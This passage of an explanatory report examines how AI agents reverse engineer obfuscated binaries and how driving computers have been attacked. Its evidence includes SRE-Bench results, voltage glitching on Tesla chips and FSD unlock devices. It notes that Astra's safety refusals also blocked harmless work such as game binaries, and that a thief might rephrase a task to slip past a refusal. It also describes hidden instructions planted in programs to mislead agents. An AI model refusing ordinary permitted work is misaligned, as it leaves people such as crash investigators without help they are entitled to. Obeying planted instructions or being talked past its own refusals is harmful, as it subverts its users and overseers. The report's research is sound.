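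GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on the harder presets, roughly as their designers intended. It averaged 3.19 points on the simplest, which decrypts the whole program at the start, and 1.93 on the two hardest. Astra scored between 5.25 and 6.00 on all eight presets, with no clear pattern by difficulty. Dependence on a server had held off the hobbyist in the Aspire contest, but fetching the key from a server didn't stop Astra, because the key has to be in memory while the program runs.

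Removing names affected the models just as unevenly. The four weakest models lost 50 to 71 percent of their score, while Astra's score did not fall. Stripping names from a binary may therefore offer very little protection against the best agents.

### From 31.5 percent to 88 percent

By August, DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind SRE-Bench, had tested five models, and the best had fully solved 31.5 percent of the benchmark. The lab's project page still gives those results. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had solved 88.0 percent in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four.

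The paper by Spence and colleagues shows that both percentages count whole binaries on which the agent completed all six tasks, although OpenAI's page says "tasks". The 88.0 percent therefore measures nearly the same thing as the 31.5 percent. But the conditions were very different. For the higher figure, OpenAI switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, removed the limits on time and steps, and used its own agent software, Codex, instead of the simple standard one.

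GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, solving 31.5 percent under the public conditions and about 56 percent under OpenAI's. On this rough comparison, the conditions account for about 24 points of the difference and the newer model for the other 32. Reasoning effort also matters a lot. Without limits, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8 percent of the binaries at its medium reasoning setting and 55.8 percent at the maximum.

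The 99.2 percent figure counts a binary as solved if at least one of four attempts was completely right, according to a private grader that a real analyst wouldn't have. For 69 of the 262 binaries, Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions. Someone trying to decrypt a car's weights could tell which attempt had worked, but a competitor with four different accounts of how a planner weighs its options would have a harder time choosing, and might have to test each one against the car.

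### Later models

Spence and colleagues have since added results for two Anthropic models, also run without safeguards or budget limits. The table shows the share of binaries each model fully solved, excluding firmware. The figures for protected binaries are averages over the eight presets.

| Model | Unprotected, one attempt | Protected, one attempt | Protected, within four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.7% | 86.7% | 98.4% |
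| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5% | 46.9% | 58.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 51.8% | 57.0% |

The unprotected group includes some easier builds that keep their names, so protection alone may account for even less of the drop than it appears to in the table. Two companies now have models that this protection hardly stops.

OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards. Fable 5.1 made almost no progress on protected binaries in the public test, but Mythos 5.1 fully solved about half of them, nearly as many as without protection. The public test may therefore have made the protection look much stronger than it was. Either the limits on steps and time or Fable's safeguards could explain this. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to a weaker model.

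No SRE-Bench scores seem to be public yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Britain's AI Security Institute did test GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated break-in to a well-defended network. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity generally, but it wasn't a test of obfuscation.

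### Defences aimed at agents

After its tests with Tigress, Elastic had Opus 4.6 help design obfuscation against itself. The researchers tried each version on a fresh agent, read the agent's reasoning to see what had helped it work out the program, and had the model fix that weakness. This produced three designs that beat Opus 4.6.

The first hides the password check under 100,000 layers of encryption, each containing part of the key to the next. The program decrypts them all in about 55 milliseconds. An agent that can't run the program has to rebuild the decryption in its own, slower script and work through the layers in order. The agent tested identified the scheme but ran out of budget after 56 minutes and nearly $10. A car could spare 55 milliseconds at start-up, but not in a planner that has to finish each cycle within 50 milliseconds. The defence is much weaker against an agent that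 can run the program, since the layers then take only 55 milliseconds to decrypt. Elastic expects the advantage to be short-term.

Another design relies on false clues. The program looks like an ordinary encryption utility, but a disguised route through a modified public library leads to the password check. Opus 4.6 found the check in the early versions but missed it in the seventh, even though the researchers had told it something was hidden. Without that hint, it accepted the decoy and stopped looking. Elastic thinks a skilled person would see through the trick within five minutes. The trick would also suit a car poorly, because attackers would know the computer contains driving software and keep looking for it.

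The last design splits the check into 20 pieces and scatters them among 3,000 similar functions. Opus 4.6 solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, because every function used the same few instructions to select the next one, and one search found them all. The researchers then varied those instructions and added 91 useless functions to the program's execution path. The agent gave a wrong answer after about 46 minutes and $8.83.

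A maze like this uses up the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, show why that might work. They gave nine models two small puzzle programs that people had analysed in an earlier study. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both about as well as the best people did. But people kept returning to the same functions, while the strong agents jumped around, collected as much code as possible and rarely looked at anything twice. The agents' approach is fast only if the code fits in the context window.

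The researchers measured 4,000 real-world binaries and found that the share whose decompiled code exceeded a context window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) ranged from 1.9 to 39.1 percent, depending on the group. Disassembly took up about twice as much space as decompiled code. A whole driving stack would probably exceed the limit even before obfuscation made it bigger.

However, agents don't have to hold everything in context at once. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search what it read earlier. Astra also solved most of SRE-Bench, whose programs contain many decoys. Filling the context window is therefore probably a weaker defence than it was in April, though no newer model seems to have been tested on Elastic's maze.

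Messages addressed to the agent have all failed so far. Elastic hid instructions in its programs to make Opus 4.6 stop early or reach a false conclusion, but none worked. Spence and colleagues tried polite notices asking agents not to reverse engineer the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 recognised in a single step that the notices did nothing, and in one setup the notices helped an agent find the protected code.

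Quarkslab recommends making the secret depend on the environment by mixing the results of the program's checks into the key. If a check fails, the program should return a believable false answer instead of crashing. An agent that settles for plausible answers might then stop there. The advice is sensible and would also hinder people, but the SRE-Bench protections already mix their checks into the keys, and GPT-6 Astra got past them. A car's software might be better protected if the key depended on something in the hardware that an emulator can't copy.

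### What a model can do and what its public version will do

The 88 percent figure is for a version of GPT-6 Astra that ordinary customers can't use. In the public-facing test, Astra produced no gradable result for 81 of the 262 binaries, mostly because it refused on safety grounds. The 81 included all 64 game binaries and all six firmware binaries. If the refusals count as failures, Astra's full-solve rate falls from 82 to 57 percent, which is still far above every other model's rate in that test.

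The refusals don't follow an obvious pattern. Astra worked on imitation malware but refused to work on games, even though neither task involves attacking anyone. So a carmaker can't assume that a public model will refuse to analyse car software, and a thief might get past a refusal by describing the task differently. According to OpenAI, the version available at launch helps with code review and patching but refuses to write working exploits, and the company planned to loosen the restrictions for defenders.

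SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also blocks Claude Opus 5 from scanning binaries for vulnerabilities. But Opus 5 produced gradable results for 256 of the 262 binaries in SRE-Bench, so the block doesn't seem to cover figuring out what a program does, which is what a rival would need to do to copy a planning method.

Restrictions also affect people with good reasons to examine the code. A crash investigator may get the same refusal as a thief and have to apply for special access.

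People can get around such restrictions by using downloadable models, which the developer can't switch off or monitor. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.2, from Chinese developers that usually publish their weights, scored almost nothing on protected binaries. This gives carmakers some time, but probably not a car's whole lifetime. Kimi K3, one of the models that matched the best people in the study by Doria and colleagues, can also be downloaded.

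### From test programs to a driving stack

No published test has given an AI agent a complete driving stack, obfuscated or not. The closest match in SRE-Bench is the firmware, which has an encrypted start-up process and several small interpreters that hide key values. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 solved all six firmware binaries in every unrestricted attempt. However, SRE-Bench supplied an emulator of the device. An analyst with a car computer would first have to extract the software, and might have no emulator for the computer's accelerator chips or cameras.

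The effect of program size is also unknown. Spence and colleagues point out that the largest real systems have hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, many times more than their programs. An agent looking for one routine, such as the check on a paid feature, may not need to read most of that code. An agent trying to explain why the car gave a cyclist more room would have to connect the perception, prediction and planning code. In an end-to-end system, the answer may be in the weights, which SRE-Bench doesn't test.

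Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model reverse engineered system software on an up-to-date mobile device and found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. This shows that agents can find useful flaws in commercial products, but it doesn't measure how much obfuscation would have slowed the work.

The newest agents also don't seem to have been tested against the full commercial protection of VMProtect or Themida, or the heaviest Tigress combinations that defeated Opus 4.6. Nobody knows yet whether these protections would raise Astra's costs by 50 percent, as the SRE-Bench protections did, or stop it.

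Agents may also be able to copy a program without reading its code, and obfuscation doesn't protect against this kind of copying. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a benchmark in which an agent can run a program but not look inside, and has to write new code that behaves the same. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that AI can already rebuild entire programs without the original source code. The programs in ProgramBench are command-line tools, which an agent can try thousands of times with short inputs. A self-driving car's planner would be harder to copy this way, because the agent would need realistic traffic scenes as inputs and could easily miss a rule that applies only in rare ones.

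## What has happened when analysts opened real driving computers?

Analysts have broken into several driving computers, and nearly all the published cases involve Tesla. No one in these cases measured how long it took to attack driving code known to be obfuscated, so the cases mainly show how well signatures and encryption held, and what analysts learned after getting past them.

### Inside the Autopilot software of 2018

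Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, published an early and unusually detailed account, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). In a 2018 talk, *Over The Air*, its researchers had shown how they broke into an Autopilot computer remotely and got around code signing, the check that new software comes from Tesla. For the 2019 study, they again gained root access (full administrative control), this time on a Model S with the HW2.5 computer, and studied its software with both static and dynamic analysis.

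The researchers met little protection once they were inside. Tesla hadn't encrypted the software image. It had stripped the symbols from the program that processes camera pictures, but the researchers complained more about the program's size, since a single data structure took up over 400 MB of memory. They also quote many readable function names, such as `autowiper_controller` and `detect_and_track`. These may have come from error messages and type records, where large C++ programs often keep some names even after stripping. The researchers don't mention flattening, virtualization or disguised arithmetic. If Tesla used any of these, the team was still able to follow a picture from the camera to the windscreen wipers.

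One large neural network handled most of the perception, including finding other cars, objects and lanes. A separate network used the fisheye camera's picture to estimate the probability that the windscreen was wet. The researchers could feed pictures to the networks and read the results, but they didn't work out what happened in between. Tesla had converted the calculations to 8-bit whole numbers and compiled some layers of its own design into code for the graphics chip, apparently for speed and not for secrecy. Because of these changes, the researchers treated the whole network as a black box.

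The researchers could fool the networks while treating them as black boxes. By making many small changes to a picture and watching the score, they raised the rain network's output from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen. A pattern on a screen in front of the car had the same effect. Hiding a real lane marking from the lane detector took patches so large that a driver would probably notice them, but a few small stickers on the road could pass for a lane that wasn't there and lead the car towards oncoming traffic. The researchers needed root access only for part of the development work, and someone using the wiper or lane trick on another Tesla doesn't need to break into it.

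The analysts also read the program that sends steering commands, and understood it well enough to steer the car with a gamepad, even at high speed while cruise control was on. Counters and timestamps protected the commands against forgery, but not against someone who controlled that program.

The researchers did not reverse engineer the controller, the part of the driving software that decides where the car should go. They saw little point in doing so because they could change the car's path by fooling the cameras. A competitor would probably want that code most, but the study doesn't show how long it would take to understand. In its 2018.24 release, Tesla fixed the flaw that had given the researchers root access.

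### A hidden boot loader in Nvidia's chip

A flaw in a chip is much harder to fix than a flaw in software. The HW2 and HW2.5 computers used an Nvidia chip, the Tegra X2, which also runs the entertainment system in some Mercedes cars. The chip has secure boot, a chain of checks that lets a computer start only software signed by its maker. The chain begins with a small program that Nvidia builds into the chip and can barely change afterwards.

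An attacker with the chip on a workbench can try fault injection, which means disturbing the chip, for example with a brief voltage drop, to cause an error the attacker can exploit. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues did this with cheap, widely available equipment in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021). They used a development module that contains the same chip, so they didn't show that the attack works on a car's own circuit board.

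Nvidia had left a second boot loader in the chip for its own testing and disabled it before sale. A voltage drop at the right moment made the chip run this boot loader anyway, and it accepted unsigned code with the highest privileges. The first success took about eight hours of automatic searching, after which the team could repeat it in under ten seconds. They copied the chip's entire boot firmware, extracted the decryption keys, and used them to decrypt the next stage of the boot process. They write that an attacker could use the same material to decrypt the later stages that a product's manufacturer adds.

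Bittner and colleagues reverse engineered the firmware with help from leaked source code for the boot firmware of two related Nvidia chips, which they say improved their understanding enormously. If Nvidia had obfuscated the X2's boot firmware, the leak would probably have undone much of the benefit. The leaked code also showed that Nvidia had written defences against fault injection into the firmware of one of the related chips, but the X2 lacked most of them.

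Nvidia repeated the experiment, confirmed the problem, and said all its newer chips of this type have countermeasures. For chips already in use, it suggested physical obstacles such as hard resin and metal shields. Bittner and colleagues point out that someone who needs only one chip could move it to their own circuit board. They also warn that a small implant could repeat the fault every time the computer starts, which would keep altered software running.

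### The layers in Tesla's own computers

In its HW3 computer of 2019, Tesla replaced Nvidia's chips with its own and encrypted the storage, which earlier versions had left readable. *Glitching AP4* (Kühnapfel, Werling et al.) gives the fullest public description of the newer design. The paper, by three researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent colleague, covers HW4 and compares it with HW3.

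When Tesla's HW4 computer starts, a small security processor first runs a program built into the chip. This program compares Tesla's root certificate with a fingerprint stored in the chip, then uses the certificate to check the signature on the next program. That program checks the one after it, and so on until Linux starts on the main processor cores. If someone changes a braking threshold in a signed file, the signature no longer matches and the computer won't run the file, but the signature doesn't hide the file's contents.

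The storage encryption hides the files. A circuit in the main chip encrypts everything on its way to the storage chips and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that depends on a secret inside that particular main chip. An analyst who removes the storage chips and reads them in another machine gets only random-looking data. Once Linux is running normally, however, anyone with root access can read the decrypted files.

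Tesla therefore gives the weights a further layer:

1. The car downloads the weights from Tesla's servers in encrypted form.
2. The server also sends the key that opens them. It signs this key and encrypts it so that only the chip in that car can recover it.
3. A second small processor, responsible for safety, decrypts the weight key. The chip then encrypts the key again with a secret of its own and saves it.
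4. When the car needs its networks, the chip recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights inside memory reserved for the accelerator.

The decrypted weights never leave this memory. Someone with the kind of access Keen Lab had in 2018 would find only the encrypted file and couldn't copy the weights from ordinary memory the way researchers did with phone apps.

### What a voltage drop got past

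The Berlin researchers had attacked HW3 first, and presented the results in December 2023 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. According to the team's own summary of the talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, fault injection gave them root access, and with it code, user data, and a unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.

Secure-IC's *How researchers attacked and broke TESLA Autopilot using Voltage glitch?* puts the equipment cost at £520, which excludes labour. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes several months of adjusting the circuitry, then "countless hours" of finding the right moment. The reverse engineering that followed was also laborious, because Tesla used its own file formats and "additional software security mechanisms", which Keysight doesn't name. Encryption kept some data out of reach, but the researchers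 recovered some of Tesla's code and video recorded by the car. Keysight believes any professional hardware lab could do the same. It sells equipment for such tests, so it has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the researchers used the most basic kind of fault injection.

Largely the same attack worked on HW4, although the team had to remove more components from the board. In a half-hour test on one chip, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one every six seconds. Each attempt lasted about 30 milliseconds, which is too short to start Linux, so a success presumably means that the chip wrongly accepted a certificate or signature. An analyst would still have to start the altered software and extract the data. Another chip might also be easier or harder to disturb.

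Kühnapfel and colleagues list what an analyst can extract after a successful attack:

- The key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.
- The weight encryption key.
- Possibly the storage encryption key, which they mark with a question mark.

The chip's root keys seem to be safe. The hardware loads them directly into the encryption circuit, so even an attacker who controls every program can't read them. But the weight key has to pass through the safety processor's memory in readable form. Tesla had protected the weights better than the key to them, and the researchers recommend keeping keys inside the hardware wherever possible.

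Anyone with the weight key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. The researchers warn that this threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", but they don't report running the networks elsewhere or working out how they drive. They also don't say whether Tesla uses the same key for every car, though a thief needs only one key and one matching file. Changing the key with each new version of the network would be a bigger obstacle, because the thief would have to repeat the extraction to keep up.

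The researchers found "no new mitigations" in HW4 compared with HW3. HW4 was already in cars months before the 2023 talk, so this doesn't show that Tesla ignored their earlier work. But hackers had used fault injection against game consoles long before then, and Bittner and colleagues had published their attack on the older Autopilot chip in 2021.

The hacker known online as greentheonly, who found the missing data in the Florida crash case (FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling*, 2025), supplied the team with hardware and answered questions. Crash investigation was one of the team's reasons for doing the work. Kühnapfel and colleagues think the opportunity for independent analysis is closing.

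### Did the researchers meet any obfuscation?

The HW4 slides describe signatures and encryption in detail but never mention obfuscation. If Tesla obfuscates its software, the obfuscation didn't stop the team from getting the keys. But the talk was about how the computer starts and handles its keys, and the speakers could easily have left out obfuscation in the planner, or never looked at the planner. The unnamed software mechanisms that slowed the work on HW3 may or may not have included obfuscation.

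The case also doesn't show that obfuscation would have been useless. Disguising the safety processor's code could have made the weight key harder to find, though the key would still have been somewhere in memory. Obfuscation would probably have done less to protect the first signature check, because an attacker who causes a fault in the processor during the check may not need to understand all of the code. An irregular delay before the check would make the fault harder to time, but Tesla can't add one to the chips it has already sold because the program is built into them.

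Obfuscation would matter most after an attack like this one. Once an analyst has the decrypted driving software, signatures and encryption no longer hide anything, and only obfuscation and the program's size slow the analyst down. No published case shows how long it would take to read the software.

### Eighty drivers and a $20 circuit board

The 80 drivers whom Seoul police referred for prosecution in October 2026 unlocked Full Self-Driving (FSD) with devices that connect to the car's internal network, so they didn't need to get past any of these layers.

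The drivers had a clear financial motive. Only Teslas built in the United States may use FSD in South Korea, and The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* quotes engineering professor Kim Pil-su as saying that these cars cost roughly 20 million won (about $13,600) more than Chinese-built ones. FSD itself costs another 8 to 9 million won. *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod* (Loynds, 2026) reports that people need only a $20 circuit board to build their own unlocking device instead of buying one for about €500. It also mentions an estimate that 100,000 Tesla owners in China have unlocked FSD, but gives no source.

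Obfuscating the driving code would not by itself have stopped drivers who only wanted to run it. The public reports don't explain exactly how the regional lock works, but suppose a function decides whether FSD may start, based on a message from elsewhere in the car that gives its region. Even if the maker virtualized the function and filled it with disguised arithmetic, it would still have to return "yes" for an approved region. If a device on the network falsely reported an approved region, the obfuscated function would return "yes" just as the readable one would.

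Even the designer of the first device may not have needed to read Tesla's code, because anyone who connects to an internal network can see the messages on it. A better defence would use cryptography to let the computer verify who sent a message.

Tesla had known about the problem for months. According to Digital Today, South Korea's transport ministry said on 31 March that Tesla Korea had reported a vulnerability in its vehicle software. The ministry then asked the police to investigate (Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*), and by late April it had counted 85 attempts. Tesla Korea released software updates to block the devices. Some of the 80 drivers may have used theirs before the updates, so the arrests don't prove that the updates failed.

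Tesla finds the devices remotely by checking cars' logs for abnormal behaviour, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*. In China it permanently banned owners it caught, including some who had paid for FSD. Some of the South Korean suspects responded by exchanging tips on hiding the activation records, as Tom's Hardware reports.

### Access, cost and repair

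The cases differ most in how close the attackers had to get and whether the maker could repair the damage. The last column is partly a judgement because Tesla hasn't published how it would fix HW3 or HW4.

| Case | Access | Equipment and cost | What the attackers gained | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Lab, HW2.5 | Remote, through software flaws | No cost given | Readable code, control of the steering, ways to fool two networks | Yes for the break-in; fooling the networks needs separate fixes |
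| Nvidia Tegra X2 | Development module in a laboratory | Cheap fault-injection equipment, no figure given | Boot firmware and decryption keys | Not easily |
| Berlin team, HW3 | Computer on a workbench | Fault-injection equipment, about £520 | Code, video, the computer's identity key | Probably not the flaw in the chip |
| Berlin team, HW4 | Computer on a workbench | Similar equipment, no figure given | Identity key and weight key | Probably not the flaw in the chip; perhaps the handling of the weight key |
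| South Korean drivers | Internal network of their own car | Circuit board for $20 or finished device for about €500 | Use of a locked feature | Yes, at least in part |

A carmaker that ranked these threats by equipment price would miss how much they differ in difficulty. The parts for the HW3 attack cost about as much as one finished unlocking device, but the attack took skilled researchers months, while a driver needs almost no skill to use the device.

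A software update can help even when it can't repair the chip. Tesla could probably rewrite the safety processor's software so that the weight key spends less time in readable memory, then encrypt the next version of the weights with a new key. A thief would then have to repeat part of the work. The update wouldn't protect weights the thief had already decrypted, and an attacker who can start altered software might keep the old version running on a computer that never connects to Tesla's servers.

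## What can protect driving software where obfuscation cannot?

A carmaker can't take back weights that a thief has decrypted, so it has to rely on protections that work before the theft or on the courts afterwards. Each alternative to obfuscation protects something different, and several are weaker against someone who owns the car.

### Secure boot and keys in hardware

Secure boot starts only software signed by the maker, so it works against anyone who can write to the car's storage but can't sign files. It doesn't stop a competitor from reading a decrypted planner.

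Voltage drops got past these checks in both Nvidia's and Tesla's chips. An attacker may also get around them by stealing the signing key, or by exploiting a flaw in properly signed software after the car has started. Another way is to install an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the chip can store the lowest version number it will accept and raise it after each update. The maker then can't easily return to the old version if the new one drives badly.

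A separate security chip can sign messages or decrypt files without revealing its key to the main processor. Someone who takes over the main processor can still use the chip to sign messages, but only while they have that car, and they can't copy the key to other computers. This is most of what a maker needs from an identity key. The chip helps less with model weights, because the accelerator needs them in decrypted form.

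### Encrypted memory in a machine the attacker owns

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect whole programs and neural networks. The processor decrypts them only inside the chip and encrypts whatever it sends to memory. Someone who controls the operating system, or reads the wires between processor and memory, should therefore see only encrypted data.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit those wires with a setup costing less than $1,000. They used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons to place a device between the memory and the circuit board of servers with Intel and AMD processors. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

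The memory encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looked the same when encrypted. This let the researchers recover a signing key without decrypting the memory. The signing program first fills a table with values it will need, then goes through the secret key a few bits at a time and uses those bits to choose a table entry. The researchers recorded what each encrypted entry looked like as the program filled the table. When the program later read an entry, they matched it to their recording and learned which bits had selected it. If each step uses four bits, the table has 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit key.

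The researchers also had to control the operating system to put the table in the part of memory they were watching. In a car, secure boot makes that control harder to get.

The researchers extracted a key that Intel machines use to prove they are genuine. With it, they could forge that proof for a computer with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected graphics processors while running programs outside the protection.

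Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its design doesn't cover physical attacks. Some users of servers with these processors have started to accept only machines in locations they can verify, such as a secure data centre. A carmaker can't do the same, because the person it wants to keep out has the car at home.

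These results don't apply directly to driving computers, whose memory is usually soldered to the board, so adding such a device takes more skill. But a carmaker faces the same trade-off between strong encryption and the amount of memory it can protect. Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server design supports up to a terabyte. A network with 10 billion weights needs 10 GB even at one byte per weight, which is more than the PC design could protect. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, which extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted data.

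### Proving to a server that the software is unaltered

In remote attestation, the maker's server sends the car a random number. A protected part of the chip signs the number together with a fingerprint of the running software, and the server checks both. The random number stops the car from reusing an old answer.

This protects anything the server can withhold, such as updates, paid services and the key to a new set of weights. It doesn't stop altered software from driving the car unless the car needs the server's approval to move, which would strand people without a signal. It also fails if someone extracts the signing key, as in TEE.fail, and it wouldn't detect a device that sends false messages on the car's internal network, because the software is unaltered.

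The server can also detect copying from ordinary communication. Basile and colleagues give the example of unusual traffic that reveals several copies of a program running in parallel. If the same car's identity key appears in Seoul and Munich within an hour, someone has probably copied the key.

### What a car can leave on a server

A car's owner cannot inspect code that runs only on the maker's server. Keeping a routine there makes it a virtual black box, which no obfuscator can do for every program.

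A car can run very little of its driving software on a remote server. It has to brake for a cyclist in a tunnel, where there may be no signal, and a planner with 50 milliseconds per cycle can't depend on a mobile network even where the signal is good. The maker can use the server for decisions that can wait, such as whether a subscription is active. Much of what a rival would want also never has to be in the car, including the training recordings and the software that trains the network.

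A compromise is to send code to the car only when the program needs it. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) describes a system that removes selected blocks from a program and has a server deliver them while the program runs. An analyst who studies only the program file can't find the missing blocks. But once delivered, they are in the memory of a machine the analyst controls, as were the server-supplied keys that failed to stop GPT-6 Astra.

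### Making one break less useful

The server in that system stores several versions of each block and can send different ones to different users, or to the same user at different times. An attack tool that relies on the exact form of a block may then fail on another car or after an update.

Testing limits how many different versions of its software a carmaker can build. If it built a separate version for each of a million cars and tested each version for one hour, the tests would take 114 years of computer time. A few dozen versions would be more realistic, and they would have to differ in more than random details.

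Weights are harder to vary from car to car. The maker can encrypt them with a different key for each car, but every file decrypts to the same network. The maker could rescale the weights differently in each car to trace a leaked copy, though a thief could rescale them again.

Frequent updates make a stolen planning method outdated, but more slowly than new versions come out, because someone who understands the March version of a planner needs much less work to understand the April version.

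### Trade secrets, and the right to take things apart

The US definition of a trade secret, in GovInfo's *Title 18*, includes programs and methods, but only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep them secret. The information must also have value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The law prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery or espionage, but excludes reverse engineering from that term.

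EU law is similar. Its requirements include reasonable steps to keep the information secret, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. Article 3 of the EU directive, in *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, allows people to study, disassemble or test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

Trade-secret law therefore generally allows a rival who buys a car to take its computer apart, learn how the planner works and use the method. Copyright still protects the code from being copied. A maker can try to prohibit reverse engineering in its licence, but someone who buys the computer second-hand may never have agreed to the licence. Even a person who did agree may not be liable for taking a trade secret. National Law Review reports that in 2012 a federal court in California held that reverse engineering software in breach of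 a standard licence wasn't by itself misappropriation. The maker might still be able to sue for breach of contract.

Obfuscation can help in court even if it delays analysts only a little. Softanics, which sells obfuscation, argues that courts treat hardened code as evidence that the secrets in it are hard to discover. That is plausible, but the company cites a 1990 case that a software owner won after distributing only compiled code, restricting access to the source and binding its employees to confidentiality. Softanics doesn't mention any obfuscation in that case. Having distributed only compiled code may be a weaker argument once an AI agent can explain such code for a few dollars, and obfuscation might then be more useful as evidence in court than as a way to slow the agent down.

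Some valuable secrets aren't in the product. The university notes *Trade secrets and software* give the example of programmers' records of methods they tried and rejected, which reverse engineers generally can't recover from the released program. For a driving network, these would include records of failed training runs.

A patent bars rivals from using a method however they learned of it, whereas trade-secret law doesn't protect a method that they reverse engineer. Foley & Lardner explain that a US patent can't cover the idea of steering a car, but can cover a program that applies AI to camera and lidar data in a specific way. The protection lasts 20 years, and in return the maker has to publish the method. The maker may also have to reverse engineer a rival's obfuscated software to prove that the rival uses the method.

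### When breaking the lock is illegal

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. This ban can apply even where trade-secret law permits reverse engineering. Encrypted storage clearly counts as such a measure, but it is less clear whether obfuscation alone does, because anyone with the file can read the code without a key.

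Carmakers have a commercial interest in these locks. They sell workshops licences for software, data and diagnostic tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Motor Vehicle Software and Data*.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions. The current rules, as published by the U.S. Copyright Office, include three that matter here:

- People may circumvent a lock on a lawfully acquired vehicle's software if this is necessary for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification.
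- Owners and lessees, or people acting for them, may get access to the vehicle's operational data, and may store and share it.
- Researchers may circumvent locks on lawfully acquired devices for good-faith security research, in conditions designed to avoid harm.

The first two exemptions exclude "programs accessed through a separate subscription service". A self-driving feature that the owner rents by the month might be excluded, even though the software is already in the car. The exemption for data would help a crash investigator working for the driver, but it doesn't mention an injured pedestrian, who may need the owner's cooperation or a court order. None of the three exemptions is a defence to claims under other laws, and none covers a competitor who breaks encryption just to copy a planner.

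Police and other government investigators have a permanent exemption for lawfully authorized work, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). The notice also says the Librarian can't exempt anyone from the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools and services. So an owner may be allowed to unlock a car for repair while a company that sells the unlocking tool breaks the law.

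The exemptions also leave out some AI research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official as saying that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the decision wasn't a judgement on its merits.

The three exemptions run until October 2027 and will probably be renewed until October 2030. On October 28, 2026, the Copyright Office said it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine further. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives the schedule.

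### Choosing what to protect

Basile and colleagues want makers to choose software protections by analysing risk, as companies already do for their computer networks. They adapt a four-phase method from NIST, the US standards institute.

The maker first lists what it wants to protect, from whom and for how long. It also notes how easily it could replace each secret after a leak, how much slowdown each part of the program can tolerate, whether the car is usually online, and whether the maker can force updates. It then works out the steps an attacker would take and looks for the easiest route. It adds a few protections, tests the result and repeats until the budget runs out or the risk stops falling. Later rounds can also obfuscate unimportant code, so that the obfuscation doesn't show an analyst where the secrets are. The last phase, monitoring, continues as long as the software is in use.

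*Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (Canavese, Regano et al., 2025) treats the choice of protections as a game. The defender chooses a set of protections within limits on overhead, and the attacker then puts effort into whichever route weakens them most. Suppose heavy virtualization scores 9 against someone who reads the planner's code but 2 against someone who watches its memory, while lighter obfuscation with anti-debugging scores 6 and 5. The attacker will pick the easier route, so the defender should compare each option's lower score, 2 and 5, and choose the lighter combination.

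Their tool makes this comparison for real programs, but its scores are partly opinion because they come from a survey of the people who developed the protections, supplemented by input from other experts and tests with professional attackers. The tool also predicts a program's complexity accurately only when no more than three protections are applied to the same piece of code. A carmaker that buys a commercial obfuscator may find it hard to get better numbers, because most vendors' licences forbid customers from publishing the results of attacks on their products.

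### A planning routine in dollars

Basile and colleagues suggest expressing risk as money. In the example below, all the figures are invented.

A planning method will be valuable for 24 months, until its maker replaces it. Each month that a rival has the method, the maker loses $100,000 and the rival gains the same amount. The rival's three engineers cost $60,000 a month, and the rival spends another $50,000 on car computers and equipment.

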